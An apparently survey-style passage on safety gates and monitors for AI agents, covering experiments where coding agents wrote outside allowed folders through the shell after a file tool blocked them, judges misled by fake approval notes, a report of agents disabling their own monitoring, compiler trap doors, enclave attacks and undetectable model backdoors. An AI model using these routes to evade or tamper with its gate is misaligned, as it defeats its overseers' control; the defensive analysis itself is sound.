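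Prompt rules can still make harm rarer, but they are a poor defence when the operator distrusts the model itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that deployed agents have already weakened the systems that monitor them. Li and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to sit outside the model, but their experiments show that placing it there is not enough.

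### Checks on one tool but not on the next

Li and colleagues treat a coding agent as an operating system, because it manages files, programs and network connections for its user. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in current agents. Only 11 carried over essentially unchanged. Another 26 existed but depended on the model following instructions or on a check that another route bypassed. The agents lacked 65 others.

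Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and source code. To test some of them, the researchers ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two mechanisms that had seemed to be missing did exist, but without adequate protection.

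Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, called bypass, but its shell had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote outside the folder through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which computer they were contacting, but a shell command reached an internal computer under all three agents. Anderson had criticised GCOS for a similar gap.

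When a user resumed an old session, all three agents loaded a forged record as if the user had written it, in all eight runs of each agent. They also accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, which matters for any gate whose approvals expire. Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success while the task kept running.

These experiments show where the checks are located but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Some of the failures occurred only in bypass mode, which users choose to reduce restrictions. In its other modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

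One way to close the side routes is to give the agent no credentials that would let it change anything. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a design for cloud computing. One service certifies a proposed change, and a broker then compares the agent's request with the certificate and checks whether the target has changed since approval. If both checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that change alone. If the agent has approval to open a firewall port but somebody has since removed that part of the network, the broker refuses the request.

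The cloud provider must reject changes from every identity outside the broker's path, or the broker will not always be invoked. The provider's access controls are therefore part of the trusted base, along with the signing keys, the service that revokes certificates and the log of past decisions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) makes a similar assumption for ARM, a program that relays an agent's tool calls. It claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties, provided that the agent has no other path to the tools.

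### Holding actions at the edge of the machine

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, avoid having to guard each tool separately. They run the whole agent in a small virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and place the monitor at its outer edge. Whether the agent calls a tool, types a shell command or runs a script that it has just written, the result arrives at the monitor as the same kind of file or network operation. The design gives three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is hostile:

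- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor has refused.

The guarantees depend on the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. Hempel and colleagues assume that this trusted base works correctly, is tamperproof and is small. They also let traffic between the agent and the company that runs its language model pass without a decision, so under Anderson's rule about exemptions, that company is also part of the trusted base.

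Kairos keeps effects reversible until release, so its monitor can wait before deciding. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a gate that always refused them would block useful work. Kairos keeps the new script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send a private key to a stranger, the monitor blocks the message and can discard the script. Kairos is thus a working example of Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton, which can hold an action back and insert it later. Kairos does not delay requests for web pages, because the agent needs the response at once.

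A short policy file lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties who may receive it. The monitor releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, came from a trusted source and the data may go to that recipient. It refuses effects that an explicit rule forbids and refers everything else to an "oracle". In the tests, the oracle was another language model that compared the action with the user's task.

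On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with 629 attacks, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks when it was not under attack, about the same as without a defence. The CaMeL defence, which fixes the agent's program in advance, let through 0.2 percent of attacks, but the agent completed only 38.0 percent of its tasks. Progent, whose rules a language model derives from the user's task, let through 11.5 percent of attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* points out that a policy written by a language model is also harder to verify.

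Hempel and colleagues then switched off the language-model oracle and had Kairos refuse every doubtful action. Kairos stopped about as many attacks as before but completed only 42.7 percent of the ordinary tasks. Most of the security therefore came from the written policy, though the gate needed the oracle to be usable.

The oracle did less well against an attacker that rewrote each hidden instruction over six rounds. In that test, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's. Hempel and colleagues leave the oracle out of the trusted base, which is correct for their three guarantees. But a mistake by the oracle can let a harmful action through, so the gate as a whole also relies on a large neural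 network that reads the attacker's text.

The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request, delays that would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model. The oracle increased the amount of text the language models had to process by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack. Because AgentDojo's tools exist only as objects in a program's memory, the researchers ran the attack tests through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. The attack figures are therefore evidence about the policy and the oracle, but not about whether an agent could escape the isolation.

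### A proof about twelve cases

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) focus on keeping the gate out of the agent's reach. They run it in a separate process and configure the agent to start only if the gate is running, so that disabling the gate also disables the agent. They object that competing products let the agent's own software decide whether to call the check.

They also machine-checked one function in the shipped code, part of a circuit breaker that stops requests when the gate has been unreachable or returning errors. Its three inputs are the breaker's current state, whether a waiting period has passed, and whether a trial request is already under way. These have only twelve combinations, and a verification tool called Kani confirmed that the function permits requests only in the right ones. The real software calls this same function, so the verified code and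 the running code cannot diverge.

The project's ordinary tests also run all twelve combinations, so the proof adds little assurance here. The proof helps establish the valuable property that the agent cannot act while the gate is unavailable, but it does not show whether a working gate refuses the right actions. A second proof covers the logic in a simplified model. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the code for evaluating the policy, signing approvals and protecting the log has tests but no proof.

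The two engineers had translated the gate from Python to Rust, and they compared the two versions on a sample of requests before each change. When they started running the full set of comparisons every day, the first run found nine differences that the samples had missed.

A more realistic trial connected the gate to a replica of the researchers' own self-modifying AI system and added an adversary built to escape. In 1,000 attempted modifications, the gate refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296. After the operator engaged a kill switch, the gate refused another 300, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign, none of 6,240 requests bypassed the gate.

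This is good evidence that the system withstands the attacks its designers thought of. But no outside red team had tested it, and the designers assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. Anderson's warning about failed attacks applies more strongly when the designers choose the attacks.

### Eighteen unsafe file operations

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested a gate that runs a file command only if the proof assistant Lean confirms that certain conditions hold. These may require, for example, that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user or is old enough to delete, or that the number of deletions stays within a limit. People wrote the conditions, so the conditions belong to the trusted base, along with Lean and the software that carries out the commands.

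Koomullil had planned to hide the attacks in text that the agent would read. But in a preliminary trial the model, GPT-5, refused to act on more than 95 percent of them, so almost none would have reached the gate. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe commands directly into the agent's work.

| Gate | Unsafe commands blocked | Harmless deletions and similar commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
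| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Lean-checked conditions | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The Lean gate did much better than the list but fell far short of Koomullil's target of 95 percent. Five of its six misses were the first five deletions in a series of six. The limit was five, so the gate allowed those and correctly blocked the sixth deletion. The other miss was a command that moved a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because its conditions for moving files did not cover the file's age. None of the six misses came from a faulty proof.

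Koomullil argues that the five deletions broke no rule, and that the gate blocked 12 of the 13 commands that targeted a condition. This describes the software fairly, but Koomullil had classed all 18 commands as unsafe, and the written conditions allowed six of them. In the error budget for the battery, these misses count toward *S*, the chance that the specification omits a harm. Eighteen hand-picked commands are too few to estimate that chance.

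### Judges that block too much

When a rule has no exact conditions, a fallible judge has to apply it. Ray tested 23 language models and specialised classifiers as judges. Each scored 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Between an ordinary task and an attack, the judges ranked the attack as more suspicious 66 to 86 percent of the time.

Ray then used examples to choose a threshold at which each judge would miss at most 5 percent of attacks. Every threshold chosen this way blocked everything, probably because of the small sample more than the quality of the judges. Each calibration used half the attacks, or 17 to 18 examples, and the method counts one extra miss to allow for the next, unseen attack. That makes the estimated miss rate at least 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent, so even a judge that caught every example would exceed the limit. At a target of 10 percent,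 which the sample could support, one of the better judges still blocked 78 percent of the ordinary tasks.

The judges were also easy to mislead. Ray added a short note to each attack claiming that an administrator had approved it. With a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way.

In a live test, an agent ran 949 episodes with each gate and without one. A strict judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 percent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

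According to Ray's theorem about refusals, a gate can change what an agent tries next, and the live test supported this. When Ray compared 389 episodes pair by pair, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Some refusals lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, so counting the attacks that a gate blocks overstates its benefit.

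### Permissions and consequences

Most of these gates check permissions, meaning whether the agent may perform a particular operation on a particular object, given what has happened so far. A gate can usually determine this from the request and its own records. To check consequences, it would have to establish what will happen afterwards.

| Gate | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
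| He and Yu | Whether a change matches a valid certificate | Whether the certified change was wise |
| Hempel and colleagues | Where an address came from and which data may go there | What the recipient will do with the data |
| Dobrin and Chmiel | Whether the agent may change a component | Whether a permitted change makes the system worse |
| Koomullil | A file's location, owner and age, and the number of deletions | Whether anybody still needs the file |

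Permissions are short to state because a person has already thought about the consequences. A rule that lets an agent delete files older than 30 days takes one line, but whoever wrote it had to believe that nobody needs those files. If that belief is wrong, the gate will enforce the rule correctly and still let the agent delete files that someone needs.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for agents state no requirements precise enough to verify. When a benchmark does state such requirements, simple symbolic checks can enforce many of them without making the agent less useful, but others still need a model's judgement. This supports using permission checks wherever they can be applied. It also suggests that the benchmarks show little about harms that are difficult to put into a rule.

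With a suitable rule, every gate in the table could enforce the battery's 50-megawatt limit, but none could determine whether a permitted order will overheat the cells. Approving each action also does not ensure that the AI does everything it should, such as recharging the battery before the evening. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) calls such omissions unfulfilled obligations.

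### Running the command first

Some consequences are easier to establish because they happen inside the computer. A gate that reads only the agent's description of an action needs that description to be accurate, and the proof in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) explicitly assumes that it is. This is a strong assumption for a shell command, since a single line can start a program that does almost anything.

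*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system before approving it. Tether records the program's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then translates these records into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and compares them with a policy written in Lean. If the policy permits every action, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

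The policy can take the agent's earlier actions into account. Suppose the agent uploads a harmless report, then copies a secret inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying passed the label "sensitive" from the inventory to the report. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as possibly containing information from the first. Because of this over-approximation, Tether will sometimes block harmless work, but it doesn't have to analyze the program.

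Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, tested Tether with one policy on two sets of realistic coding work. Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 percent in the other. That result excludes attacks through background services and databases, whose internal activity Tether can't trace in detail, although it can block all access to them. It also excludes attacks that involve no forbidden flow of information, such as code that quietly does the wrong calculation.

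The trusted base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network relay, the translation into actions, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. The policy's author can use Lean to prove, for example, that the policy never allows network access after the agent has read a secret file, but that proof covers only a small part of what people have to trust. Even a gate without a world model can fail Anderson's size requirement, because people must also trust the large system it runs on.

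Tether can test a command on a copy of a folder because the copy is easy to make and harmless to discard. Power grid operators have no spare grid on which to test an order to a battery, and they can't undo a fire if the order causes one, so they have to test it in a model.

### Two robots on nine squares

Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* describes a gate that does contain such a model. Two simulated robots move on a 3×3 grid with a shared battery and one hazardous square. An untrusted planner proposes a move for both robots and attaches a certificate stating the result. The gate calculates the result itself and rejects the move if the certificate differs. It then applies three rules: the robots may not share a square, neither may enter the hazard, and the battery may not fall below zero. The trusted core is 31 lines of code, and one check takes 0.36 microseconds.

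The robots can reach only 96 states, from which they have 1,176 possible moves, so the developers tried every move, which is the kind of complete test Anderson wanted. The gate blocked all 672 unsafe moves and admitted all 504 safe ones.

The same core also controlled two other simulations. In one, an orchard, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so picking the last apple in a patch kills the patch permanently. Four greedy agents left all 36 squares barren after 200 steps without a gate, and none with it. The gate has to check consequences here, because picking the last apple looks just like picking any other.

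But the same 31 lines controlled three worlds with different rules, so the line count presumably leaves out the description of how robots move or apples grow, which is also part of the trusted base. Errors in that description couldn't affect these tests because the simulation and the gate followed the same rules, but a real robot can skid on a wet floor. The demonstration therefore tests the checker well but doesn't test for model error, the largest item in the battery's illustrative budget.

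Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes impractical as the system grows. Ignoring the battery, two robots on the small grid have 56 safe arrangements, while ten robots on a 10×10 grid with one hazard have about 6×10¹⁹. Checking a single move would still be fast, but testing every arrangement would be infeasible. Tesseract Academy expects larger systems to need symbolic model checking, a method that reasons about many states at once. It has not yet supplied a machine-checked proof of the 31 lines.

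The teams that ARIA funds would be the obvious source of a larger demonstration. ARIA's list of these teams covers work on modelling languages, probability and the certification of agents, but includes no report of a gatekeeper in operation. The agency has also repurposed the part of the programme that was to apply gatekeepers in practice. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project at PSAL Oxford, is close to the battery example. It plans to coordinate flexible electricity use through several learning agents, and says that grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. Its first objective is to develop a series of test problems.

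## Attacks on the hardware, the tools and the model beneath a gate

Designers who isolate an AI agent from its gate usually assume that the machine runs the gate's software faithfully and that this software is what its developers wrote. Anderson's panel trusted the hardware but not the software, and Anderson wanted a mechanism that nobody could alter, by program or by hand. Someone who helps build or maintain the system may be able to alter the mechanism without attacking the finished product.

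### Trap doors from builders and maintainers

A trap door is a hidden feature that lets anyone who knows about it get past the security controls. In 1972, manufacturers maintained nearly all operating systems, and Anderson pointed out that their customers had no way to certify that nobody had inserted a trap door. The panel therefore wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment. It also wanted someone to certify that compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, were free of trap doors, or to check their output independently.

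The study's second volume describes an attack through maintenance, in which the attacker sends the operators a rigged update that looks legitimate, or intercepts a real one and alters it. Karger and Schell created a trap door by altering one routine in the Multics supervisor so that any caller who supplied a certain 72-bit password could read or change any word of the supervisor's memory. The work took about 18 hours and $80 of computer time. A tester guessing passwords at random would have had about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ per attempt of noticing the trap door.

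They told Honeywell, the manufacturer, which removed the trap door before it reached other sites. They also planted a change in the software that Honeywell sent to its customers, including the Pentagon. The change was harmless, but altering one instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors revealed an odd error code.

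### Compilers that reinsert a trap door

Both changes were in machine code, so recompiling the system from clean source code would have removed them. Karger and Schell also described a trap door that could survive recompilation. An attacker alters the compiler so that it adds a trap door whenever it compiles the supervisor. The attacker also makes the compiler detect its own source code, so that it adds the same alteration to the new copy when it is itself recompiled. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others, still a trivial sum for a foreign agent.

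*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a working compiler attack on UNIX. The altered compiler made the login program accept an extra password known to the attacker. Once the altered compiler was in use, Thompson could delete every trace of the attack from its source code, and each new copy of the compiler would still contain it. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from software they have reason to distrust. According to NYU lecture notes, a worm used a similar attack in 2009, altering the Delphi compiler so that it infected the applications it built.

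A compiler could do the same to a gatekeeper by recognising the proof checker's source code and adding an instruction to accept any certificate containing a certain number. A proof about the source code would remain correct but would not apply to the running program. A person could look for the extra instruction by hand in a program as small as Appel and colleagues' checker, but the operating system underneath it is too large to search that way.

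### Rebuilding the software and comparing

One defence is to have several people build the same program. A build is reproducible if independent parties can compile the source code into bit-for-bit identical files. If an attacker has tampered with the publisher's build machine, the published file will then differ from everyone else's.

This is now fairly normal practice. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, would block new packages from its next release if others could not reproduce them, and said in a follow-up message that the team would allow some exceptions. The Reproducible Builds project lists 95.2 percent of that release's source packages (35,675 of 37,469) as reproducible on ordinary PC processors.

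These figures show that comparison is possible, but *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users benefit only if independent verifiers rebuild the software and something warns users about mismatches, and that very few such verifiers exist. Reproducibility also declines over time. According to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a failed check on a program that once passed may indicate an attack, so this decline makes real attacks harder to recognise.

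Comparison also fails if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they all get the same corrupted file. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) provides a test for this case. Suppose that $c_A$ is the suspect compiler, $s_A$ is its published source code, and $s_P$ is the source code of the older compiler that produced it. The tester also needs a different compiler, $c_T$, that does not contain the same trap door. Writing $c(s)$ for the program that compiler $c$ produces from source $s$, the tester compiles twice:

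$$\text{stage}_1 = c_T(s_P), \qquad \text{stage}_2 = \text{stage}_1(s_A).$$

Stage 1 is a fresh copy of the older compiler. A different compiler produced it, so its machine code may differ from the original's, but it should behave the same way. It should therefore compile $s_A$ into the same file as the original did. If stage 2 matches $c_A$ in every bit, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file.

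Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including a small one with a deliberate trap door and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. A tester can extend the method to the whole operating system by treating it as part of the "compiler".

However, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, which may be malicious. The test also has to cover every version. An attacker could put a self-copying trap door into the source code of version 2 and remove it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, version 3 would contain the trap door even though its source code was clean.

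Another approach is to build software from source, starting with a program small enough for a person to examine completely. The Guix project starts with one of only 357 bytes. *Please review the draft for January's report* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2026) notes that a student has since ported this method to NixOS, another Linux distribution. The tools are therefore probably the best-defended layer beneath a gate, provided that the gate's developers use these defences.

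### Enclaves and people with access to the machine

Thompson warned that malicious code gets harder to detect at lower levels, and that a trap door in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to find. Attackers can also interfere with a processor that has no trap door. Researchers have recently interfered with enclaves, which are regions of memory that a processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program is running in the enclave. A regulator could use an attestation to confirm remotely that a battery's owner is running the approved gate.

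In 2025, research teams broke the enclaves of both Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors. In Battering RAM, De Meulemeester and colleagues placed a circuit board costing about $50 between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic to a newer type of memory and recover the keys that sign attestations. A battery owner with such a key could convince the regulator that the approved gate was running while using an altered one.

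Both attacks required physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also required control of the operating system. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Anderson's panel similarly left locks and guards to others. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the owner wants the gate to work, but it leaves the regulator with little protection against a dishonest owner.

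### Memory faults caused by software

Some hardware attacks need no physical access. In many memory chips, a program that reads the same rows very rapidly can change another program's bits in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that this works on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. The attacker only had to run a program on the same Nvidia A6000 card as the victim. Changing one bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to less than 1 percent.

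Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which corrects single-bit errors. The researchers found that this slowed some programs by up to 10 percent. They saw no such faults on the two other Nvidia cards they tested.

An operator can avoid the danger by always running the AI and its gate on separate chips. This is easy for a proof checker, which can run on its own cheap processor. A gate that estimates risk with a large neural network needs its own graphics processors, which may cost nearly as much as the AI's. Keeping a gate small therefore helps make it tamperproof as well as verifiable.

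### Hardware that reacts to tampering

Banks already store cryptographic keys in devices that erase the keys when sensors detect someone opening the case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably compliant hardware relies on this kind of tamper detection. The battery's power electronics could be built to accept only orders signed with the gate's key. Opening the gate would then erase the key, so the gate could no longer give orders and the battery would fall back to its default.

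*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, applies the idea to AI chips. A "guarantee processor" monitors the chip's use and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering. The design is for cases where governments or companies do not trust the chip's owner, which ordinary enclaves do not cover.

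Tamper detection also depends on a model of possible attacks. The sensors may react to drilling, light or extreme cold, but a proof that nobody can reach the keys covers only the methods of entry in that model. An attacker with a laboratory and several spare devices can look for others. Such hardware could still make cheating much more expensive than it was with the $50 board.

The guarantee processor is called flexible because its rules can change after the chip is sold. That avoids replacing the hardware whenever a rule changes, but anyone who can authorise an update can change what the chip allows.

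### Updates to the world model

Even a gatekeeper with perfect software needs updates, because battery cells age, engineers replace pumps, and the grid gets new lines. Anyone who can change the world model or specification can change which orders the gate accepts without touching the checker. This is the rigged update that Anderson's panel described, but with a false statement about the battery instead of malicious code.

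ARIA's original answer was to have people audit every AI-written patch and keep the models under version control, which records each patch and its author and lets people restore an earlier version. The records help establish who approved a mistake, but preventing the mistake depends on the reviewer.

Studies of software review give reason for caution about relying on it to find vulnerabilities. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people code with a common flaw, and 60 of them could not find it even after being warned it was there.

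A gatekeeper's reviewers would probably have more time, better tools and more specialised knowledge than the reviewers in these experiments. But the experiments used ordinary flaws, whereas an AI might write a patch specifically to get past its reviewer. Wheeler notes that programmers have held contests for code that looks innocent but does something malicious. He recommends simple measures, such as reformatting code before review and forbidding confusing constructions. Designers could also build these measures into a language for world models.

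How reviewers respond to a planted error also matters. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors and an AI submits 20. If they reject the bad patches but keep accepting others from that AI, the chance that at least one error gets through is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. If they stop accepting its patches after catching the first planted error, the chance falls to 10 percent, because an error gets through only if the first one does. However, reviewers would have to distinguish planted errors from honest mistakes, which may be very difficult.

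Two patches that each look harmless can also be dangerous together. One might lengthen the interval between orders from five minutes to ten, and the other might confirm that cells warm by at most three degrees in five minutes. If the model still applies the three-degree limit to each interval, it now underestimates how much the cells can warm.

Over-approximation makes some patches easier to review. If the specification stays the same, a patch that adds possible behaviours to the model can only make the gate refuse more orders, while one that removes behaviours can make it accept more. If software can prove that a patch only adds behaviours, reviewers can spend most of their time on the other patches and demand measurements to support them. They would still have to watch for refusals that leave the grid short of power.

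Wheeler's warning about intermediate versions applies here too. An AI might get a false temperature limit accepted, obtain approval for a controller that will run for a month, and then correct the limit. Reviewers who compared only the first and last versions of the model would see nothing wrong. When someone withdraws an assumption, the gate therefore has to cancel the approvals that relied on it.

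### False readings from sensors

Reviewers who demand measurements and monitors that compare the model with reality both depend on sensors. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them during the attack, so the plant appeared normal to its operators.

Comparing sensors with one another helps only if the attacker does not control too many of them. Power grid operators use software that estimates the state of the network from many meters and looks for readings that disagree. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that an attacker who knows the network and controls enough meters can make the readings agree on a false state, so the software does not detect the attack.

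In the paper's simplified model, a defender needs to protect only a set of meters that could determine the whole state by themselves, because any false state would then disagree with at least one protected reading.

The same problem could affect the battery's estimated charge. An attacker who falsifies both the voltage and current readings can make both indicate a charge far below the true one. Digital signatures would show that the readings came from the right sensors, but an attacker could still falsify a temperature reading by cooling the thermometer. A separate heat switch inside each module could disconnect the cells above a fixed temperature, which would provide some protection that does not depend on the estimate.

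### Backdoors that nobody can find

A neural network in the trusted base adds another place to hide a trap door. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests partly because someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without its trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out how hard to detect such a backdoor can be.

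One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The altered network checks whether small details of its input hide a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered network and the original disagree. Testing therefore won't reveal the alteration, although someone who examined the network's internals might notice the added signature check.

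The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete network and its training data. It applies to certain simple networks that use random features, and its security depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. The attacker trains the network with the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

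A gate could try to avoid the problem by accepting only networks with a proof that no small change to an input can reverse the answer. No such proof exists for a network with the backdoor. But for these networks, no efficient program can find the proof for honest versions either, because such a program could be used to tell honest networks from backdoored ones. The gate would be safe, but it would also have to reject the honest networks.

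The result leaves open a defence similar to reproducible builds. If a public source supplies the random numbers, other people can repeat the training and compare the outcome. This removes the freedom to choose those numbers, which the second construction exploits, but it does not remove errors in the data. Retraining a very large network would also be expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations can prevent an exact match.

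### The AI, outsiders and the operator

Anderson's tamperproof requirement mainly concerns tampering by whatever the mechanism constrains, which is the AI in the battery example. The AI can submit certificates that exploit bugs in the checker, disturb memory on a shared chip, or persuade an engineer to change a limit, though it cannot insert a circuit board into a server. Running the checker on a separate machine and setting strict rules for accepting certificates can prevent much of this. However, an AI that writes patches for the world model is also one of the builders, and Anderson's panel wanted every builder to be security-cleared. Operators can stop the AI that runs the battery from proposing patches, but a related model that writes them may share its aims or its errors.

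Outsiders have to get in through a supplier, a network, a sensor or a building. Independent builds, signed updates and locked rooms make this harder, and the operator has good reason to pay for them because an attack would damage its own battery.

Those defences do little against the operator, who has the keys to the building and can usually approve updates. An operator who wants more revenue could raise a temperature limit or connect the AI directly to the power electronics. To prevent this, someone other than the operator has to control the signing keys, and the equipment has to reject unsigned commands and resist physical changes.

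A company that buys a gate to protect its own battery may not need a secure enclave. Dalrymple's original political aim depended on one, because governments and companies that agreed to use frontier AI only behind gates would want evidence that their rivals were doing the same. That evidence would have to come from machines in the rivals' own buildings, and the 2025 attacks showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its enclave with inexpensive equipment.
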